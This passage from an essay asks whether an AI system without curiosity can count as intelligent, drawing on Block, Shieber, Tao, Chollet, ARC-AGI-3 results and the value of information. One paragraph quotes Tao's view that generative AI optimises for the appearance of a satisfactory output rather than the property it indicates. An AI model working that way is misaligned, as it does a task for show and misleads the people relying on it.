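The other charge is chauvinism, that Block refuses to count any mind unlike ours as intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block agrees that it would be absurd to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. His view rules out at least one way of producing replies without requiring any particular way. He says the lookup table lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles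 of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more, but he thinks he doesn't have to, since a definition of life that made paper clips alive would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. That is a fair reply, though it gives us little guidance about anything between a lookup table and a person.

### The size of the table

The table would be very large. If a conversation is 100 words long and the speakers use a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. Most of them are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, meaning that a reader who has seen the text so far is about as unsure of the next letter as of a coin toss. At five letters a word, 100 words contain 500 letters, which leaves about 2⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, plausible strings. For an hour-long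 conversation, Block's rough figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in the hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

The team can save space by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each remark, so that only the other party's words multiply the entries. If she types half of the 100 words, the tree still needs about 2²⁵⁰ branches, or 10⁷⁵, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

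Block's machine has only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes that a lookup table could logically pass the test but still defends it, arguing that a judge talking to a real machine can rule out a lookup table with overwhelming probability.

Shieber first argues that a machine's performance on a sample of conversations is evidence of its general capacity. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red part of the board, the red part very probably covers more than half of it. In the same way, a machine that could handle only half of all possible conversations would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling 75 out of 100 chosen at random. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. So a machine that keeps passing can almost certainly handle a large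 share of untested conversations.

A lookup table would need to have all of those stored. On a crude estimate, the universe has room for no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since the table doubles with every extra bit of conversation, it would fill that space after about 670 letters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A better estimate from physics, based on surface area, lowers the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits. (The branching tree would last perhaps twice as long, which hardly helps.)

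A table the size of the universe would also be slow, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounted for this delay and calculated that a table could cover about 27 seconds of conversation, or 18 with the surface-area limit. A ball of storage one mile in radius, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds. By the same arithmetic, a table of about a terabyte would run out after nine words.

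Whether physical impossibility matters depends on the question. It makes no difference to what intelligence is, and there Block wins. Shieber's own improved criterion says that the system must not store a number of replies that grows exponentially with the length of the talk, and that is a condition on its insides. But for someone deciding what to think of an actual machine, it matters a great deal, and there I'd side with Shieber—

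at least as far as a pure lookup table goes.

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have proved that the test is sufficient. His calculation doesn't rule out a hybrid machine that Block mentions, which combines a fairly small tree with some conversational tricks. It also assumes that the judge may ask anything. If she keeps to subjects the makers have prepared for, the transcript will look just as good, but she will learn very little from it. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration. Success on a fixed list of tasks is also weak evidence that an assistant is intelligent, because a few thousand stored answers fit on any phone.

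### Whether the fault lies in what the machine says

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

It is hard to say what is wrong with the machine's behaviour. One candidate is that a tape recorded last year contains nothing about this morning's news, but Block points out that a castaway like Robinson Crusoe would be equally ignorant, and the tape does contain sensible reactions to being told the news, as it does to everything else. More generally, the programmers can copy a real person. If the tape holds what Aunt Bertha would say to any remark, any fault in an hour of the machine's conversation is also a fault in an hour of hers. Ben-Yami's side could count more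 as behaviour, such as the ability to carry on into a second hour, but the programmers could then write a longer tape.

### What this does to the uncurious system

The definition of the uncurious system covers which tasks it completes but not how, so the system could conceivably be a gigantic table of stored answers. The proof of the owner's lemma would then have been in the table before she asked for it, and any credit would belong to whoever worked it out. If Block is right, such a system is not intelligent, and the ability to achieve goals in many environments is not enough for intelligence.

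That verdict would be the same if the machine behaved like a curious, self-questioning person. The team could have modelled the tape on a more inquisitive aunt, with conversations in which she asks about the other person's work, returns to a point that puzzled her and withdraws an answer she has begun to doubt. Since adding this behaviour wouldn't make the machine more intelligent, the lack of it is unlikely to be why the machine isn't intelligent.

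The objection doesn't apply to a version that works out its answers. This version reads the lemma, tries a construction, finds the step where the construction fails and tries another. Block has this kind of processing in mind when he talks about principles of learning and problem solving, and he never mentions wanting to know. Somebody could still argue that richness of processing includes curiosity, but they would need an argument other than the table example.

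Real systems, on the other hand, can do what Jones did. For example, an assistant can send a lemma to a stronger model and copy back the proof. Its owner gets her proof whether the assistant wrote it or copied it. Whether she should call the assistant intelligent depends on whether she counts the other model as part of it.

Near the end of his paper, Block describes a harder case, a robot that contains a complete description of your psychology and uses it to calculate what you would say. He thought the robot was arguably unintelligent because it would only be simulating your thinking. If so, a language model trained to predict human writing might also be unintelligent, even when it works everything out, because it is working out what a person would write. Block later told Shieber that his claim about the robot went too far. That seems right, because a system can't predict the next line of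 a proof that nobody has written without doing the mathematics, or something that does the same job.

### Cleverness and intelligence

Writing on Mastodon in December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a distinction that fits real systems better than Block's table does. He doubted that current tools were close to genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means", was becoming a reality. Those means may involve chance or brute computation, and may be fallible, impossible to interpret, or traceable to tricks in the training data. They can still succeed at more and more tasks, especially when strict checking removes the failures. Tao compared the effect to learning how a magic trick was done, when awe fades or turns into technical respect. He said cleverness and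 intelligence tend to go together in people, but much less so in AI tools.

Most of the items on his list describe mathematicians too. They guess, make mistakes, reuse a trick from an old paper and often can't say where an idea came from. A stronger item is that the means may be "ungrounded". Tao (2026) later explained this word in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writing that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output and not for the property that the output is supposed to indicate, a fault shared by students who write whatever the examiner seems to want.

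That fault can't appear in the answers of a system that completes every task, but it could remain in part of the system. For example, a generator could produce millions of plausible proofs, and a checker could reject all but the sound ones. The system as a whole would be perfectly reliable. Tao would presumably call it clever, and Block's question about the richness of the processing would still be open.

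Tao's view of what AI can do has changed since then. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's site, quotes him in March calling current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In September he and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which accepts that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. His October slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), describe AI performance as "extremely jagged", astounding in some directions and inadequate in others. He doesn't withdraw his distinction between cleverness and intelligence in any of these sources, and someone can become much more impressed by a system's cleverness and still think that it isn't intelligence.

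The August essay also makes a stricter demand: "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete". Tao complains that AI tools reveal little about how they reached a result, whereas human authors can describe their insights and false starts. But his demand is a standard for mathematics, not for the mind of whoever found the proof. The uncurious system could meet much of it on request, since explaining a proof to a human expert is another task it could complete.

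### Intelligence as an activity

*Process-Constituted Intelligence*, published in August 2026, goes further than Block. It holds that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of that activity. The paper contrasts this activity with looking up a stored answer, and attributes it to honeybee swarms choosing a nest site as well as to people.

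The paper distinguishes three ways a machine can match a person. Weak equivalence means producing the same outputs for the same inputs. Hard equivalence, the strictest, means following the same step-by-step procedure using the same basic operations, which the paper considers too much to ask of a machine. Strong equivalence falls between the two and means sharing seven features of the process: trying and revising, returning to the work over time, coping with uncertainty, responding to the material, judging which problems are worth pursuing, answering to other people, and being changed by the work.

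Its example of a merely weak match is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models built for the particular tasks. But it often still fits those choices after experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests it isn't using what the instructions mean.

A system without curiosity still revises its work and answers objections whenever a task calls for it. Its weakness is that it chooses what is worth pursuing only when asked to.

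Defining intelligence as an activity has some awkward results. The paper uses "intelligence" for the exercise of mental capacities rather than a stored competence, so the assistant would be intelligent while it worked on the lemma but not while it waited for the next request. Nor would a mathematician be intelligent in dreamless sleep. And if failed attempts are part of intelligence, someone who sees the proof at once seems to show less of it than someone who needs ten tries. Defenders could reply that the quick solver made her failed attempts earlier, during years of practice. That is plausible, but the same reply could be made about a machine's training, and the paper describes the same loop of action, feedback and correction in reinforcement learning.

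### Problems that nobody had solved

A system that solves open problems challenges all of these views. Nobody could have written the answer on a tape, so the system isn't echoing a stored answer in the simplest sense. Tao's August essay describes a test with this advantage, the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Referees judged four AI systems that used models available in late May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts how AI has since solved much harder problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem.

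Novelty alone doesn't rule out elementary processing, however. A very simple program could print every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one proves the lemma. If a proof exists, the program will find it eventually. It would be as unintelligent as Block's machine, but would rely on unlimited time instead of unlimited memory. But an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 symbols. A system that finds a proof of that length in a few days must be very good at choosing what to try, which is Shieber's argument with speed as the evidence.

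Cleverness in Tao's sense falls somewhere between blind search and a mathematician's insight. To place a system in that range, it would help to know how many candidates it went through before it succeeded, and how good the rejected ones were. A generator that needs a million attempts relies mostly on the checker, unlike one that needs three. Tao notes that public reports often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help.

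People who have read the results can at least judge the ideas in them. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than impressive calculation. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "tremendous ideas" in the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October, though he also called them atrociously written and said that some were wrong. Good ideas are hard to explain as random guesses passed through a strict filter. But this is still evidence about the results rather than how they were produced, and a defender of Tao's distinction could say that readers see good ideas because the filter removed the bad ones.

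Someone who holds the process view may doubt that these systems are intelligent because none of them frames the problem it solves. This is partly true of famous open problems, which mathematicians posed long ago. Yet solving a hard problem usually requires restating it, finding the intermediate claim that would settle it, and deciding which special case to try first. The owner's assistant has to do all of this to prove her lemma, even though she chose the lemma.

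The last of the seven features, being changed by the work, is harder to attribute to the assistant. A mathematician who had spent a month on the lemma would find the next one in the area easier. The assistant might keep what it had learned, or it might start again from nothing and still succeed.

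## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He treats the skills themselves as products of intelligence. Intelligence in this sense is almost entirely a matter of being changed by the work, so it matters how the uncurious system comes to complete its tasks. It might have every skill from the start, or it might learn each one when somebody asks for it. The owner could not tell these two versions apart from her bookings, but by Chollet's definition the version that learns may be highly intelligent, while the other has no intelligence at all.

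### How to buy a skill

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are generally intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and someone who can learn it can learn much else. Chollet argues that we can't infer the same about a machine, because its makers can give it any level of skill without giving it a general ability to learn.

One way is to build the knowledge in. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every possible query, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet says that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof, because it could not learn anything else. Block would agree that the chatbot is not intelligent, but on the grounds that it does so little processing.

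The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation copies the move from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise. He also mentions a real system, OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

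In 2019, Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time worked much like a program that picks its moves from a store. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, but said that high skill alone could never show that they did.

He gives the same answer to the complaint that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine succeeds. In his view, people who make this complaint confuse a process with its product. The researchers who built a chess program showed intelligence in building it, and the program is the product.

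### The formula

Chollet's mathematical framework treats intelligence as a property of the learner and skill as a property of the program it writes. The learner, which he calls the "intelligent system", writes a "skill program" for a task as it practises. During practice, it is given a situation, responds through its current program, receives feedback and updates itself. When practice ends, it produces a final program, which responds to new situations without the learner's help.

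In simplified form, the learner's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in a chosen scope, of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The *scope* is the set of tasks that count, weighted by how much we value each. Chollet thinks this choice is unavoidably subjective and recommends tasks that matter to humans, so he rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. *Priors* are the share of a task's solution that the learner contains when it starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during practice, relative to the length of the solution. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution found in neither the learner's starting state nor the simplest program that would have handled the practice perfectly.

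A small example shows why practice may not be enough. Suppose a learner has to label points on a line as true or false, and in practice it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1, which is true, that rule wrongly labels it false. A longer program that kept both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet argues more generally that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that past situations didn't require.

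The full formula also accounts for the different courses practice might take, so it gives less credit to a learner who succeeds only some of the time. It measures the length of solutions by Kolmogorov complexity, so it is no easier to calculate than the Legg-Hutter measure. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and doesn't regard it as the "one true" definition.

### The same skill at different prices

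Two systems might each solve 90 of 100 unfamiliar tasks, one after 10 practice attempts per task and the other after 10,000. An ordinary benchmark would give both 90%, even though the second system needed 1,000 times as much practice.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers for these two systems and two others with the same 90 successes. The "prepared" system needs only one attempt at each task because its makers trained it beforehand on thousands of similar ones. The "finished" system starts with its 90 solutions and never learns anything.

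| System | Attempts per task | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Prepared | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Finished | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the quick learner, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.45. The slow learner's experience is so large because Chollet counts a piece of information again each time a learner receives it without absorbing it. Here each attempt offers 0.08 of the solution, and the slow learner needs 10,000 attempts.

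The prepared system scores ten times lower than the quick learner, even though it needs only a tenth of the practice, because it starts with 95% of each solution and has at most 5% left to work out. The finished system learns nothing new. It has nothing left to generalise on the tasks it can do, and it fails the other ten, so it scores zero.

### Learning on request

Zero is a strange score for a system that might outperform every human, and which the Legg-Hutter measure would put near the top. It also seems unfair to experts, since a surgeon who has done an operation a thousand times would get no credit for doing it again. But her zero means only that the operation is a bad test of how well she learns. She might pick up an unfamiliar procedure very quickly, while the finished system would get zero on that as well.

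A system that has stopped learning probably could not complete every possible task. People keep inventing new tasks, and any program small enough to build would have to work out how to do many of them after encountering them, which is learning in Chollet's sense. The uncurious system is therefore more realistic if it can learn.

Suppose the owner switches to accounting software that came out after her assistant was built, and asks for the month's invoices. The assistant reads the help pages, makes a test invoice, finds that the tax field takes a percentage, not an amount, and then gets all the real invoices right. It has learned a skill from very little experience, so it scores well under the formula. It would get the same score if it had also been curious about the software, because Chollet states that he does not attempt to model why a learner pursues its goal.

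The assistant also does not have to remember the software next month. Chollet keeps the mathematics simple by having every learner begin each task in its original state, although he says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. An assistant that forgets the owner's lemma overnight would therefore score no lower on the simple version of the measure, regardless of how it fares on the process view.

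Chollet mentions curiosity once, in a footnote about children. They play games and learn facts that don't bear on their current decisions, often out of curiosity, and this prepares them for situations nobody could have predicted. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get the most sweets would be badly educated. The uncurious system doesn't prepare this way between requests, so it may well start a new task with less relevant knowledge than a curious one would.

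That is a disadvantage, but it would not necessarily lower the system's score, because facts picked up through idle reading count as priors, which are in the denominator. Chollet makes an exception for learning strategies, which he says should not be subtracted from a system's intelligence because they "*are* intelligence". So to show that curiosity matters on his definition, one would have to show that it makes a system better at learning, not just better informed.

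### Games without instructions

Since nobody can fully measure what a system already knows, Chollet recommended tests that assume only what people probably know from birth. This includes basic geometry, small numbers, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and apply the same change to a new grid.

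Training data eventually improved models' skill on ARC too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says that developers probably trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for the colours, although the prompt had not mentioned the codes.

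The foundation therefore built a different kind of test, called ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals." It consists of 135 original games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In one game, the player must discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

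Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one without having seen it before, not that everybody did. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This is a somewhat tougher standard than the typical tester's performance, because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

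A system's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Counting actions is a practical substitute for measuring the "experience" in Chollet's formula. A system that quickly understands the game will use fewer actions than one that tries everything until something works. The test accounts for priors only by trying to choose games in which no one has a head start.

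### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Their successors that spring did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why. Models often noticed what a key did but never worked out how it fit into the whole game. In the bucket game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found the turning key by its fourth move and saw the dipping by its sixth, but never connected the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the second because it kept to the same theory. The first-level win illustrates Chollet's argument, because the model succeeded without showing any evidence of learning.

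ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning state. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong.

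The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for the second setup in July. With that setup, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of the bucket game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

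*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher figure to the harness, the software around the model, which did add 37 points. But the harness gave Astra no information about the games. It let the model keep its own train of thought, as every human tester could, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

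Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's results list, which runs to late November, shows GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The standard setup remains harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%.

### Whether the models learned the games or had bought the skill

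A sceptic could apply Chollet's argument to these results. Scores rose from below 8% to nearly 100% in two months, and developers could have trained their models on thousands of imitation games. If they did, the models would resemble the prepared system in the table. Such training is less likely to be the whole explanation because the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones that developers can study.

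Astra's notes also suggest that it was learning. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs explicit models like these, found the result impressive. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked, and that the key question was how robust the ability was.

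Astra's network did not change while it played and wrote these notes. But a program that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and uses them on the next level is acquiring a skill, even if the skill exists only in its notes and reasoning. It therefore makes more sense to treat the model together with its notes as the learner than to read Chollet's scheme strictly, which would make the training procedure the learner and Astra the program it produced. Astra's training then counts as priors to the extent that it is relevant to the games, and nobody has measured how relevant it is.

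A system can use few actions and still be expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other things an intelligent system might use sparingly, but he leaves them out of his formula.

### What a system must do to win

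However much the training helped, a system cannot win these games by following explicit orders. It has to press keys to see what happens, guess what counts as winning, and drop guesses that fail. This exploration doesn't by itself show curiosity. ARC Prize introduced the test to measure the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt", but Astra was following an instruction when it explored. In the standard setup, every model receives a prompt that includes "Your goal is to win" and has to find out how.

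The foundation's paper describes an agent as setting goals from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". With that prompt, the cues may be enough without the drive. The model has to identify the game's goal, but its reason to pursue that goal comes from outside, as it does for the uncurious system. People in the study also had an outside reason to play, since they received $5 for each game they solved.

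Developers have also written explicit procedures for exploring. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what had happened so far, and plan with it. The models reached about 99% on the public games in July with no change to their networks. Those games are easier than the private ones, and Chollet would credit part of the result to the people who designed the procedure. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a smaller agent that tests its hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without a learned policy for exploring.

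As on the Legg-Hutter measure, curiosity could lower the score, because a player who kept trying keys after learning how to win would use more actions. The test rewards only as much exploration as the goal requires. It doesn't measure whether a system would start a game unasked or wonder about anything after winning.

ARC Prize does not say that Astra has reached AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world." Every game has a winning condition to find, whereas a scientist may spend years on a question that has no good answer. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas. The test would presumably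 still ask for those ideas, so a system that never has one unprompted could pass it.

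## Curiosity as a motive and as a way of acting

If intelligence is a matter of learning new skills, as Chollet holds, one could argue that the uncurious system is not intelligent, because intelligence requires learning and learning requires curiosity. The second premise is easy to accept because curiosity and learning go together in children, and a child who never wondered about anything would probably learn very little.

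Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* because he kept hearing this inference from economists, longevity researchers and technologists. He thinks they conflate three meanings of "curiosity". The word can mean something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us because it made our ancestors do useful things, or the useful things themselves, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until it is explained. People can have the drive without valuing it, as when someone keeps reading about a stranger's divorce but wishes they could stop.

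Soares compares curiosity with the instinct to survive. A robot that goes out for coffee has to avoid trucks because, in a phrase he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The robot doesn't have to fear death to do this. It can reject a plan that puts it in front of a truck because that plan wouldn't deliver the coffee. Similarly, an AI could investigate surprises because doing so helps it complete its task, without feeling curious.

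The argument depends on what "curiosity" means. If it means useful behaviour, the conclusion is only that an intelligent system must be able to explore, which the uncurious system does whenever a task requires it. If it means a motive, somebody still has to show that learning is impossible without one.

Learning doesn't always require even curious behaviour. In its first stage of training, a language model learns a great deal from text its developers give it, without choosing any of it. A learner has to explore only when nobody has already collected the information it needs, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

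### What a piece of information is worth

An agent can decide when to explore by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do at its goal if it learns something before acting. Suppose the assistant has to say whether the last train to Lyon runs on a public holiday. A right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. Before answering, it can run a test that always gives the right answer but takes 5 points off its score.

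The assistant can expect 95 points if it tests before answering. At 60% confidence, it can expect 60 points from answering straight away, so it should test first. At 97% confidence, it can expect 97, so it should answer without testing. A second agent gets a curiosity bonus of 4 points whenever it tests, which makes testing look worth 99.

| Confidence | Answer now | Test first | Test first, with bonus |
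|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 95 | 99 |
| 97% | 97 | 95 | 99 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 | 95 | 99 |

The agent with the bonus tests at both 60% and 97% confidence. At 97%, it gives up 2 points of real reward to learn something it was already nearly sure of. But the two agents act differently only when confidence is between 95% and 99%. Below that range both test, and above it neither does, so someone who watched them for a week might not be able to tell which one had the bonus.

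Information has value in this calculation only if it could change what the agent does. If the test were right just 90% of the time, an agent with 97% confidence in its answer should keep that answer even when the test disagreed, so the test would have no value to it.

Knowledge can also be useful later. Suppose the same question will come up twice, and the agent won't find out in between whether its first answer was right. At 97% confidence, two untested answers are worth 194 points on average. Two tested answers are worth 200 points minus 5 for the single test, or 195, so testing is now the better choice.

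Whether the assistant should run the test therefore depends on whether next month's booking counts towards its goal. It will skip the test if its owner has told it to treat every task separately, which will leave her slightly worse off over the year, but it will run the test if she has told it to look after all her travel. The broader instruction solves the problem without curiosity. A curiosity bonus would solve it too, but it would also make the assistant run the test even if she were never going to Lyon again.

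Sometimes nobody can say in advance what a piece of knowledge might be for. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt. A curious person might dig there just to see what is underneath and find treasure, though it seems that no calculation would have recommended digging.

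The supplement's answer is that people already have a rough sense of which oddities are worth a look. We investigate a squawk from the bathroom and might glance at the patch of dirt, but we don't check every morning that our hands are still attached. A mind without curiosity could study past cases like these and act on the averages. If one odd patch in 500 hid something worth 1,000 points, a look would be worth 2 points on average, and the mind would look whenever looking lost it fewer than 2 points. It might even choose better than people do, since people aren't especially curious about what is useful. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by Thor's anger, and the far more useful mathematical explanation often bores students.

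However, the averages have to come from past cases, and a new branch of mathematics has none. There, a calculation based on a bad guess may do worse than a simple rule to look into anything odd. The bonus of 4 points is roughly that kind of rule. So a designer might reasonably add curiosity to a system that tends to underestimate the value of information, though there is less reason to do this as the system's estimates improve.

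### Whether a system can become capable without the drive

In a reply to Soares's post, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that curiosity has no special status among abilities, and that training by reward will produce it only where it raises the reward. Curiosity benefits an agent only if its surroundings are new to it but not hopelessly unpredictable, it can remember and use what it learns, and it lives long enough to make up for the time and effort of learning. Gwern notes that plants are never curious and that the young are much more curious than the old.

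Gwern explains play in the same way. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body within minutes, so it wouldn't need to play. A large group of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. Each robot could keep acting on one guess about the world until it succeeded or broke, and the network they share could learn from all of them.

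An experiment in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) supports part of this account. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for winning. The same machines stayed in place for 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and always choosing the best machine scores 1, the model scored 0.70, while two standard methods with exploration built in scored 0.61 and 0.50. The model's score fell to 0.04 when new machines arrived after every round, and to −0.05 when it could remember only its last few moves.

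Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without repetition or memory. The scores don't establish that, because a player that explored a lot but then met new machines, or forgot what it had found, would also score near zero. Their record of the model's movements in a small maze is more direct evidence that it explored when exploring could help. It gradually explored further from the start, and in later rounds it mostly kept to routes that led to the goal and avoided the holes. Some of this exploration may have been accidental. Even when they trained the model to maximize reward in the current round only, it kept exploring the slot machines, which they attribute to randomness in its estimates.

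Training can also fail to teach an agent to explore, even when exploring would increase its reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) examines problems in which an agent has to give up reward in the early rounds to get more later. The leading methods of the time trained agents on their total reward, and the agents got stuck not exploring at all. A method that explored first did much better. So Gwern is right about which agents would benefit from exploring, but too confident that reward alone will teach them to do it.

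Another commenter on Soares's post agreed that a superintelligent system could plan its way into behaving curiously, but asked "how do you get there?" A beginner can't estimate what information is worth, because that takes knowledge it doesn't have yet. A drive to find things out would give it something to work on until it can. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post about AI that learns somewhat as brains do, lists an innate drive for curiosity among things that are "plausibly essential for general intelligence".

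The slot-machine experiment doesn't answer this objection, because Rentschler and Roberts generated the training data by choosing machines at random. With only three machines, random choices soon cover all of them, but nobody would find a proof of the owner's lemma by typing at random.

Language models offer a better answer, since they acquired most of their ability by reading. Gwern suggests that people have explored so much, partly by making mistakes and attempting idiotic stunts, that a network trained on the records may not need to explore for itself. If so, its learning depended on the curiosity of the people who did the exploring. This answer is weaker for knowledge that nobody has yet, although rewarding a system for passing an automatic check can take it somewhat beyond what it has read.

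Even if the objection is right that no system could become this capable without a curiosity drive during training, the finished system might still lack the drive. A curiosity bonus is a term in the training score, and developers can remove it at the end. But its effects might remain. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* concedes in a note that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts and desires about information. That would make an uncurious system harder to build, but it wouldn't make the system less intelligent once built.

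### Rewards for surprise and for progress

To make a machine curious, designers have to decide what to reward. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding surprise. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation, and it gets more reward the further off the prediction is. It therefore goes where its predictions are poor, which is often where it has most to learn.

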